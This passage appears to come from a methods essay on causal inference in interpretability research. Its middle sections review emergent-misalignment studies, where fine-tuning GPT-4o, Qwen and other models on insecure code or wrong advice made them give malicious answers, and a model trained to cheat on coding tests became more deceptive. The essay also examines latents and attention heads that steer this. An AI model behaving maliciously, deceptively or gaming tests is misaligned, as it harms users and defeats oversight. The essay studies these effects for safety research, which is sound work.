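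When a feature and a behaviour emerge together in one run, that is a single observation, however many checkpoints show it. Repeating the observation in more models adds less evidence than it seems to, because models develop on similar schedules and many abilities may appear in the same period. In the Pythia models, for example, previous-token heads emerge at about the time the models begin to answer test questions better than chance.

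Olsson and colleagues supplemented the evidence from timing with two interventions. First, they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed more easily, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the heads' formation. Second, they switched off induction heads in trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to depend on these heads. They called the evidence only suggestive for models that also had MLP layers, which process each position separately, because in-context learning in those models could also come from interactions between the two kinds of layer.

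Later researchers questioned how far the result extends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Few heads were in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of one type except those also in the top 2% for the other. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples.

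Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than words near its beginning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used both this measure and accuracy on 19 tasks with worked examples, on three models. Removing function-vector heads lowered task accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the improvement over the course of a text. The original claim holds up better for the measure it was based on than for in-context learning in general. Two behaviours that share a name and improve together during training can depend on different heads, and their training curves would not show this.

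Removing heads also needs a control, since a model may get worse no matter which heads it loses. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore compares removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads.

### When timing is evidence

Timing is more informative when the onset varies between runs. Suppose a researcher trains ten models with different seeds and records when the feature and the behaviour first appear in each, which gives ten pairs of onset times. If the behaviour appears late in the runs where the feature appears late, a timetable shared by all runs cannot explain this pattern. With ten runs, the correlation between onset times must be at least 0.63 to be significant at the 0.05 level in a single test.

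This requires checkpoints that are close together compared with the variation in onset. Trott's checkpoints, for example, were too far apart to show small differences between seeds. The researcher also has to fix the definition of onset in advance. A feature may seem to precede a behaviour only because its measure is more sensitive or its threshold is lower.

Some runs may also learn everything more slowly, for example after a spike in the training loss, which would delay both the feature and the behaviour. To check for this, researchers can record when several unrelated abilities appear. If these are equally late in the same runs, the shared delay is little evidence of a specific link between the feature and the behaviour.

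A deliberate change to training, such as the one Chen and co-workers used to shift the representation of syntax, can distinguish between these explanations if it moves the feature without slowing everything else. Lowering the learning rate would be a poor choice, since it could delay both the feature and the behaviour even if they were unrelated.

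## Fine-tunes of one base model, and what interventions add

Repeating pretraining with deliberate changes is expensive, so researchers who study a particular kind of misbehaviour usually fine-tune one base model in several ways and then intervene on its activations. In one example, known as *emergent misalignment*, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Several groups have since looked for an internal feature behind the broad misbehaviour that follows such narrow harmful training.

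### One latent in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They made a dataset for each subject and type of answer, plus one of secure code and one of insecure code, for 26 in total. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three seeds and graded the models' answers to 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour. Only the models trained on wrong answers or insecure code became misaligned.

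They then searched for the features involved:

1. They took an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o and computed each latent's average activation on the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the 2.1 million latents by their average increase in nine misaligned models, one for insecure code and one for the obviously wrong answers in each subject. They kept the top 1,000.
3. They *steered* the original GPT-4o with each of these, adding a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the activations, and kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment.
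4. They adjusted the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

Subtracting these latents from misaligned models also reduced their misalignment. The strongest was latent 10, numbered by its rank in step 2. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent.

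How much a latent's activation rose was a poor guide to the effect of steering with it. The final ten latents include one ranked 573rd by this increase, but none of the top nine.

Latent 10's activation also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, so it separated the two groups perfectly. The number of models in this comparison is not given in the text. If it included all 26 datasets with three seeds each, there would be 78 fine-tunes, all from one base model. Fine-tunes that differ only in their seed can be nearly identical, and all the advice data came from the same generation process, so even 26 would overstate the number of independent cases.

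Perfect separation by chance is common among 2.1 million latents, but it is an unlikely explanation here because Wang and colleagues chose the latent for its effect under steering. They also found that steering the original model towards latent 10 made the wrong answers in every advice dataset more probable, and nearly all the datasets of correct answers less probable. Fine-tuning on wrong answers would therefore strengthen the latent.

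### Exceptions within the same lineage

Wang and colleagues also measured latent 10 in GPT-4o fine-tunes that they had not used in the ranking. In models trained on mixtures of right and wrong data, the latent was already clearly more active at 5% wrong data, while misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health and 75% insecure examples for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

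The reverse happened in some models fine-tuned on answers and code written by people. These models, including some trained on harmless data, gave misaligned answers although latent 10 was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, because the misaligned answers were less malicious and came with many incoherent ones. That may be right, but if researchers put every exception in a separate category, the association becomes perfect by definition.

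The latent can rise in a model that shows no misalignment on the main test, and misalignment can also occur without such a rise. A rise without misalignment may be useful as an early warning. Either exception could cause a threshold taken from the original comparison to misclassify other fine-tunes of the same base model.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Strengthening some of them made misaligned models behave well again, but weakening many of the most effective ones in the original model caused little misalignment. So a feature that can reverse misalignment is not necessarily one whose loss caused it.

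### Three Qwen fine-tunes with shared heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether misaligned fine-tunes use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. All three runs used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

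To find the heads, they used 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned response. For each model they computed a misalignment direction, the average difference between its activations on the misaligned and the aligned responses. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. They tested all 368 heads in the layers before layer 23.

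Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each model's top five had been picked independently at random from 368 heads, the chance that all three models would share three or more heads would be about 1 in 70 billion. The full rankings agreed less closely, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.60.

Haseeb and Tahir next had each fine-tune answer nine other prompts 16 times while they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five.

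| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In each model, replacing the top five left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets. With only ten random sets, the p-value for a single model can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. Resampling the prompts gave 95% intervals for the difference from the random average. These all excluded zero, but the medical model's interval was wide, from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

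### Why the heads would agree anyway

The three rankings were not independent, so the figure of 1 in 70 billion does not apply. LoRA left the original weights unchanged in all three models, so head 1 of layer 21 started with the same function in each. A head with a large output, or a strong connection to layer 23, could rank high regardless of the fine-tuning data. All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, close to where Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect. The runs also used the same seed and learning rate.

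The evaluation responses add to the agreement. The medical model wrote both responses for every prompt, and Haseeb and Tahir computed each model's direction by running it on these same texts. The texts differ in style and content as well as in harmfulness. The original model would probably give a similar direction on them, so the three directions may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning, and similar directions favour similar heads. Computing each direction from the model's own responses would remove this source of agreement. Ranking the heads of a harmless fine-tune would show how much of the remaining agreement comes from the base model.

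Another test copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune into another. This restored on average between 59% and 119% of those heads' effect on the preference for misaligned responses, but the test again used the medical model's responses. The fall in misaligned answers is stronger evidence because the models wrote those answers themselves.

Separate pretraining runs can put the same function in different heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, pretrained a 51-million-parameter language model six times on stories mixed with a task that required recalling a code word. All six runs learned the task, but the selection method picked a different set of heads in each. In the first run it picked four heads in layer 0, and removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the second run it picked heads in layers 6 and 7. Removing the heads at those same layer 6 and 7 positions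 from the first run's model left its accuracy at 84%.

Removing the four layer-0 heads from the second model hurt its performance about as much as removing its own selected heads, so the separation was incomplete. Still, a researcher could not have found the second run's heads from the first run's list. The three heads in Qwen2.5-3B may likewise be specific to that base model.

### What a common base model controls

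Like any comparison within a lineage, these studies avoid confounding from pretraining but not from differences in fine-tuning data. They also cannot show whether the link holds in another lineage. Suppose the effect of the feature varies between base models:

effect in a lineage = average effect + deviation of that lineage

Let τ² be the variance of these deviations, and s² the variance of the estimate within one lineage. An estimate of the average effect from one base model has an error variance of τ² + s². More fine-tunes reduce s² but not τ², and τ² can't be estimated from a single base model. With G base models, the error variance is (τ² + s²)/G. Results from fine-tunes of GPT-4o alone, or of Qwen2.5-3B alone, have G = 1.

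### Tests on other base models

Other researchers have found causally important features for emergent misalignment in several base models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct shared by four subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. The first intervention acts during training, so it tests whether the behaviour can develop without the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found a latent that controls misalignment in fine-tunes of both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

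These results support the general idea that a few directions can control the behaviour. They do not show that different base models have the same feature, because each study found its directions separately in each model.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to transfer a direction between base models. Syed fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code and computed a direction for each from the difference between the fine-tune and its base. Syed then counted how many of 115 responses contained code or references to insecure code. This count is a narrow proxy for misalignment, since unwanted code is not necessarily harmful.

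Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of such responses by 21 to 51, and in three of the four families random directions had little effect. Syed then used a regression to translate each direction into the other models' activations. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular directions of the same size had comparable effects. The transferred directions therefore probably worked by disturbing the model generally.

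Even within one base model, the direction can depend on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from fine-tunes of Olmo 3.1 32B. Those for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. They then tried to remove misalignment from the medical model:

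| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

A comparison with random directions would show whether the rise in the last row is specific to the insecure-code direction. But the result already shows that a direction from one misaligned fine-tune does not always work in others.

Li and colleagues propose a different predictor, the distance between the base model's activations on a prompt and its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was negative in all 12 combinations of six models and four datasets that they tested. It averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The models came from three developers, so this is better evidence of generality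 than a result from one lineage. However, the size of the correlation is inflated because they averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. The correlation also describes differences between prompts and does not predict which training runs will be more misaligned.

They also argue against the persona explanation. When they told the original models to behave maliciously, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem, because fine-tuning could increase a persona latent's activation mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The average direction for each dataset would then contain both the latent and features specific to that dataset.

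The fine-tuning method can also affect the result. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned and moved it along a persona direction. Training all the weights on the same data did neither. A study that used only LoRA would therefore miss a case where the misalignment does not appear.

### Steering and natural differences

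Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour in a particular model. Whether natural differences in the feature explain differences between runs also depends on how much the feature varies. If its effect is linear and it is unrelated to the other causes of the behaviour, then

share of variance explained = (effect per unit × SD of feature / SD of behaviour)²

where SD is the standard deviation across runs. Suppose that steering by 10 units raises misbehaviour by 40 percentage points, or 4 points per unit. If the runs naturally differ by only 0.5 units, the feature accounts for a standard deviation of 2 points. If misbehaviour has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the feature explains just 4% of its variance, despite the dramatic effect of steering.

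The effect may not be linear either. In the first round of steering, Wang and colleagues added a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. A change that large may have effects that smaller natural differences do not.

Replacement avoids this problem because it uses values that occur in another model. By restoring the original outputs of five heads, Haseeb and Tahir tested how much the actual change in those heads contributed to the misbehaviour. Assuming the original model never misbehaves on the nine prompts, the heads account for about 41% of the misbehaviour in the medical model, 75% in the financial model and 73% in the sports model. These shares compare each fine-tune with its base. To explain differences between two fine-tunes, a researcher would swap values between them, as Chang and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

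### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often choose SAE latents by a *discovery score*, such as the correlation between a latent's activation and an output. Guo and colleagues proved that such scores generally cannot determine the effect of changing the latent.

For example, suppose an activation has two parts that always have equal values, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first part gives a slope of 1, although changing the first part alone does nothing. We cannot tell from natural data which part matters, as with the two-node network in the Dead Salmons paper. More generally, if an intervention moves the activations in a direction that is absent from the natural variation, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

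Interventions on high-dimensional models normally change activations in directions that don't vary in the observed data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most eleven, whose activations can differ in at most ten independent directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions. Similarly, thirty training runs can differ in at most 29 independent directions, so correlations across the runs cannot alone determine the effect of changing a single latent.

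Inside a model, gradients supply the missing information. For a small intervention,

effect ≈ average over prompts of (change in activations · gradient of output)

where the dot multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds the results. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with the prediction from a regression in four pairs of a model and an SAE. For latents selected by a discovery score, the median gradient estimate was only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the regression slope, and small steering experiments agreed closely with the gradient.

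The difference changes which latents a researcher would choose. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method ranked the candidate with the largest effect under stronger steering first, across 28 combinations of a model and a task. The gradient did so in 16 cases, the discovery score in three and the regression slope in one. However, the gradient's estimate was wrong by more than half for most latents when the steering was five times as strong as the latent's highest observed activation.

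For example, when Gemma 2 9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. The GPT-4o study used them this way, steering with 1,000 latents and keeping only ten.

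### Do causal tests make comparisons between runs unnecessary?

Researchers who can intervene may still need population statistics, though not for every result. If switching off a feature stops a model from misbehaving, that result needs no correction for ancestry, and the proof by Guo and colleagues shows that correlations could not have replaced it.

For a claim about one model, this argument is largely right. It fails for claims about training runs in general, because different runs may produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms, and one run may contain several. In this invented example, A and B are two mechanisms that can each cause misbehaviour:

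| Run | Mechanisms | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | B | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | A, with B as a backup | 40% | 38% | 40% | 5% |

A researcher who studied only run 1 would correctly find that A causes its misbehaviour, but would be wrong to expect the same in run 2. In run 3, removing A has almost no effect because B takes over, so A appears unimportant even though it normally produces the behaviour.

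Such backups exist in real models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust when a researcher removes an earlier one, so the test can underestimate the earlier component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main mechanism first, then looks for components that have become important. It concludes that a component's causal importance depends on which other components remain.

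Backup mechanisms also affect what steering can show about differences between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Steering is like the sudden silencing. A run in which a feature is naturally weak has had all of training to develop another mechanism, so its behaviour may differ from that of other runs much less than steering would suggest.

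Researchers can combine the two approaches by repeating the intervention in many runs and treating the size of its effect in each run as one observation. They can then estimate how often runs depend on A and check whether removing A has a larger effect in runs that have more of it.

### Random controls vary too

Comparing the removal of selected attention heads with the removal of just one random set can be very misleading. Xu tested which heads let Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, continue a repeated sequence. The intact model predicted the next token correctly in 4.05% of cases. Removing 11 heads selected for this function lowered the figure to 0%.

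As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. This raised accuracy to 36.05%. Taken alone, the result would suggest that those layers contain heads that strongly suppress the ability. Xu then repeated the control with eight more random seeds, and did the same for two other models:

| Model | Intact | First control | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
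| Pythia-1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The first random set of heads removed from Pythia-1B as a control gave the most extreme result of the nine, and further tests showed no consistent mechanism behind it. The eight later results had a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points, twice the drop from removing the selected heads. Removing the selected heads still gave lower accuracy than removing any of the nine random sets, but with nine sets the p-value can't be lower than 1/10, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

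Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough otherwise. But an ordinary-looking result can come from a very variable distribution. If the first control for Pythia-1B had happened to give 4%, nobody would have repeated it, and they would have missed the variability. Syed had a similar problem with Gemma, where one random direction had at least half the effect of the real one but three others did not.

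The variability also differs between models, so a study that intervenes in several runs needs a set of random controls in each. Suppose a researcher tests 19 random sets of heads in each of ten independent runs and counts the runs in which the selected heads have a larger effect than all 19. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, this would happen in one run out of 20 on average, and in three or more of the ten runs only about 1% of the time.

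## Comparisons across public model families

An association found among fine-tunes of one base model may not hold for other base models, and few research groups can pretrain enough of them to check. A researcher can instead download dozens of public models, measure the same feature and behaviour in each, and pay only for running them. Some public models are also far larger than any a university could train. But nobody assigned their training at random, so they differ in many ways at once.

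### What differs between public models

König and colleagues treat this kind of research as a problem of causal inference. For a fixed training recipe, they define the effect of a change as

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

They then distinguish four kinds of validity. Statistical validity is whether the estimate is precise enough, and internal validity is whether it reflects a causal effect. External validity is whether the effect also holds for the recipe of interest, and construct validity is whether the measurements capture what the researcher means by them. Comparisons of public models are weakest on internal validity because of *confounders*, variables that influence both columns of the comparison. The last column below shows what researchers can usually find out about each confounder.

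| Confounder | How it could link a feature to refusal | Available to researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Each has its own architecture and safety policy | Yes |
| Release date | Architectures and safety training both changed over the years | Yes |
| Size | Larger models may represent more concepts and follow rules better | For open models |
| General capability | Better models may have the feature and recognise more harmful requests | Through benchmarks |
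| Training data | Some datasets contain more refusals written by chatbots | Rarely |
| Post-training method | One method may change both the feature and refusal | Often only in part |

If a feature and a behaviour are linked only through one confounder, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the confounder. For example, if release date has a correlation of 0.8 with a feature and 0.7 with refusal, the feature and refusal will have a correlation of 0.56, although neither affects the other. With 20 otherwise independent models, a correlation above 0.44 is significant at the 0.05 level, so this false association would be significant about three times out of four.

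Calendar time is a confounder in published work too. König and colleagues cite evidence that newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, which could reflect better architectures or training data more similar to the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and co-workers tried to separate these explanations by fine-tuning all the models in their sample on data relevant to the test. This reduces the advantage of models that had already seen such data, but the comparison then measures how well a model adapts rather than what it learned in pretraining.

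Adjusting for every known confounder leaves few degrees of freedom in a small sample. With 20 models from five developers, the developer indicators, date, size and capability add up to seven covariates. The partial correlation must then reach about 0.55 to be significant, and differences in undisclosed training data can still bias it.

A feature's effect may also differ between families. Suppose a feature raises misbehaviour by 8 points per unit in a family with 15 models and lowers it by 4 points per unit in a family with five. If the feature varies equally in both, a pooled regression with family indicators gives (15 × 8 − 5 × 4) / 20 = 5 points, which is wrong for both families. König and colleagues point out that pooling families makes estimates more precise but less applicable to any particular recipe.

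### General capability as a common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a higher figure, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

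Some of this agreement comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates correlate more strongly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Model size also explains part of the agreement. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Kearns calls the dominant factor a proxy for size, but most of the correlation remained after the adjustment.

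In 2024 Ruan and co-workers used the common factor to make predictions. Their *observational scaling laws*, as Kearns describes them, reduce public models' benchmark scores to a few principal components and use those to predict performance on a new task. Such predictions do not require knowing why the scores move together, but a claim about a specific feature does, because any feature that becomes more common in better models will predict almost every score.

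The same problem affects measures of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) concluded that around half of AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and training compute, so gains in capability can be mistaken for progress on safety. Scores for truthfulness and alignment correlated strongly with capability, while scores for bias and calibration correlated only weakly. Measures of sycophancy and of the risk of helping with weapons correlated negatively with capability.

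Newer results show how much such correlations depend on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), capability had a correlation of −0.45 with a misalignment measure across 21 models, +0.07 across 19 models added later, and −0.16 across all 40. Correlations within single organisations varied in sign and averaged near zero. After adjustment for capability, safety still differed between organisations, with effect sizes of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks, on a scale where 1 means the organisation explains all the differences in rank. For these two measures, adjusting for capability but not for developer would have left the larger confounder in place. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly finds a pattern tied to Anthropic's Claude models once the general factor is removed from benchmark scores.

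Adding a benchmark score to the regression may also fail to adjust for capability correctly. If a feature and a behaviour have correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with true capability and no other connection, adjusting for a benchmark score with a reliability of 0.8 still leaves a correlation of 0.21 between them. That correlation would rarely be statistically significant with twenty models, but it would be highly significant with a few hundred. Adjustment can also remove part of a feature's real effect. A feature that helps a model keep track of long instructions may raise capability and, through that, compliance with safety rules, and holding capability fixed would remove this indirect effect.

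Behaviours can have a common factor too. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that measures of honesty, resistance to manipulation and other aligned behaviour form a general factor of their own. A feature that correlates with one of these measures will therefore probably correlate with several, and those correlations are not independent evidence.

### Twenty-one models from five families

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested four internal measures against cross-lingual transfer in 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and checked for several confounders. Each measure is meant to show how similarly a model represents different languages. Cross-lingual transfer is how well a model does in other languages after fine-tuning on English examples only.

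The measure that did best, interlingual local overlap (ILO), is high when a word's nearest neighbours in the activations often come from other languages. Average neuron correlation (ANC) compares how single neurons respond to a sentence and its translation. GMM dominance measures how often a word fits another language's cluster of activations better than its own language's cluster. The fourth measure is CKA, applied here to the same sentences in two languages. For the last column of the table, the researchers shuffled the transfer scores only within each model family.

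| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Adjusted for size | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

ANC looks almost as good as ILO in every column except the last. ANC's correlation comes mainly from differences between families, and one family, OPT, was trained on mostly English text and did poorly on everything. Without OPT, the correlation fell to 0.64 for ANC and 0.78 for ILO. Holmström and colleagues put the effective sample size for comparisons between families at "closer to five" than 21. With five families, even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

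The result for ILO is less secure than it looks. Its p-value of 0.014 is the smallest of four, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.056. The checks also control for model size and family only separately. Shuffling within families does not remove the effect of size, and in most families the larger models had both more sharing and better transfer. A regression that included size and family indicators would control for both, but with 21 models the remaining correlation would need to be about 0.50 to be significant.

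### Measuring relatedness from outputs

Family names are a crude guide to how closely models are related. Jäger makes the same point about languages, where using one common effect per family treats Spanish as being as close to Greek as to Portuguese. Making the same mistake with models would treat two fine-tunes of the same Qwen model as no closer than two separately pretrained generations of Qwen. Developers often do not disclose the training history needed for a finer measure, but researchers can estimate relatedness from the text the models generate.

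Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure of genetic distance between populations. They treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele. The similarity of models A and B is

S(A, B) = Σ P_A × P_B / √(Σ P_A² × Σ P_B²)

where P is the probability of a continuation and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance is −ln S. If A continues a prompt with "4" 80% of the time and "5" otherwise, and B does so 60% of the time, then S is 0.94 and the distance is 0.06. The researchers used 128 prompts with 32 samples each, and compared only the first four characters of each continuation because models divide text into tokens differently.

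Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models and recovered most known families. For five Mistral fine-tunes with a documented history, the method reproduced the true family tree from mathematical prompts. With prompts about code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Most of the closed models were harder to place because their chat interfaces add hidden text to the prompt. The method also partly mixed together OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model, which Yax and colleagues attribute to similar training data.

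Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, calibrated a similar measure against documented relationships among 32 open models. They gave each model 250 prompts and took the 20 most likely next tokens predicted from a layer near the end. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on either list, then averaged the results. To correct for tokens that are common whatever the prompt, they subtracted the overlap between lists for different prompts.

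| How the two models are related | Raw similarity | Corrected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tune and its base model | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes within one lineage group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known link | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The first two rows are based on three pairs each, and their order depends on which fine-tunes are included. All three fine-tunes in the second row are distillations of DeepSeek's R1, which means DeepSeek trained them heavily on R1's answers. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B had a raw similarity of 0.81 to its base, far above any pair with only training data in common. The ranges also overlap, so a single score cannot establish how two models are related. For each of five R1 distillations, the true base model was among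 the two most similar of 33 candidates, but it ranked first for only one of the five.

Public weights can give firmer evidence than developer names about whether two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models with the same architecture came from separate training runs. On 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, including six trained from scratch, its tests reliably distinguished related pairs from independent ones. They also indicated that a leaked Mistral model was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a link that would not appear in a table of developers.

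### Predicting performance from lineage

If related models behave similarly, a model's relatives should help predict its scores. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, 2025) tested this on 2,934 models from a public leaderboard. Their simplest method predicts a model's answer to each question by averaging its relatives' answers. A second method learns a list of numbers for each model and each question, and penalises large differences between a parent model's numbers and its child's. They compared both methods with a neural network that uses a model's architecture, size and type instead of its lineage.

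| Method | 18 test models from one Qwen family | 200 test models of many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Learned numbers with lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Architecture, size and type | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The figures are correlations between predicted and actual performance. The second column is better evidence, because a correlation of 0.719 from 18 models has a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.89, even if the models are independent. The learned method also uses similarities between questions, so its advantage does not come from lineage alone. The average of relatives uses only lineage, and its correlation among the 200 varied models was twice that of the neural network.

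How strongly models inherited a behaviour also depended on the behaviour. Within the Qwen family, the average score of a model's relatives had a correlation of 0.612 with the model's own score on a test of multistep reasoning, but only 0.175 on a test of instruction-following. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than reasoning. Refusal may be similarly changeable, so researchers should estimate how strongly a behaviour follows lineage before deciding how much to correct for lineage.

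### Why the family tree is tangled

Merged models are common, and developers often make them by averaging the weights of other models. In the Qwen family that Tamura and colleagues studied, 81 of 143 models were merges. A relatedness matrix can represent merges, but a tree can't. If a merged model inherits the average of its two parents' effects, its expected covariance with each parent is the average of that parent's variance and the covariance between the parents. If each parent has a variance of 1 and the covariance between them is 0.6, the merged model's expected covariance with each is 0.8.

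*Distillation*, which trains one model on another's outputs, links models without passing on any weights. The R1 distillations started from Alibaba's or Meta's weights and were trained on text from DeepSeek's model. In the TokenPrint comparison, the nearest relative of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillation was another R1 distillation with a different base, and its own base was only slightly further away. Undisclosed training on a rival's outputs would link two families in the same way.

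Shared web data can also link models from different organisations. Several organisations trained models on the Pile, a public text collection. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with three such groups of models, this time using the final output. The corrected similarity was 0.43 for both GPT-NeoX-20B and RWKV, even though RWKV has a different architecture. It was 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another company and divides text into different tokens, and 0.15 for pairs with no documented link. Such overlap can make separate models poor substitutes for independent observations. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged the same software packages, and their answers had an average correlation of about 0.52. Together, the five gave about as much information as 1.6 independent judgements.

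Linguists have a similar problem with languages that borrow from their neighbours. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) acknowledges that its family-tree models account only for inheritance, not contact, and suggests adding effects for geographic areas. An analysis of language models could similarly include an effect for each shared dataset or teacher model.

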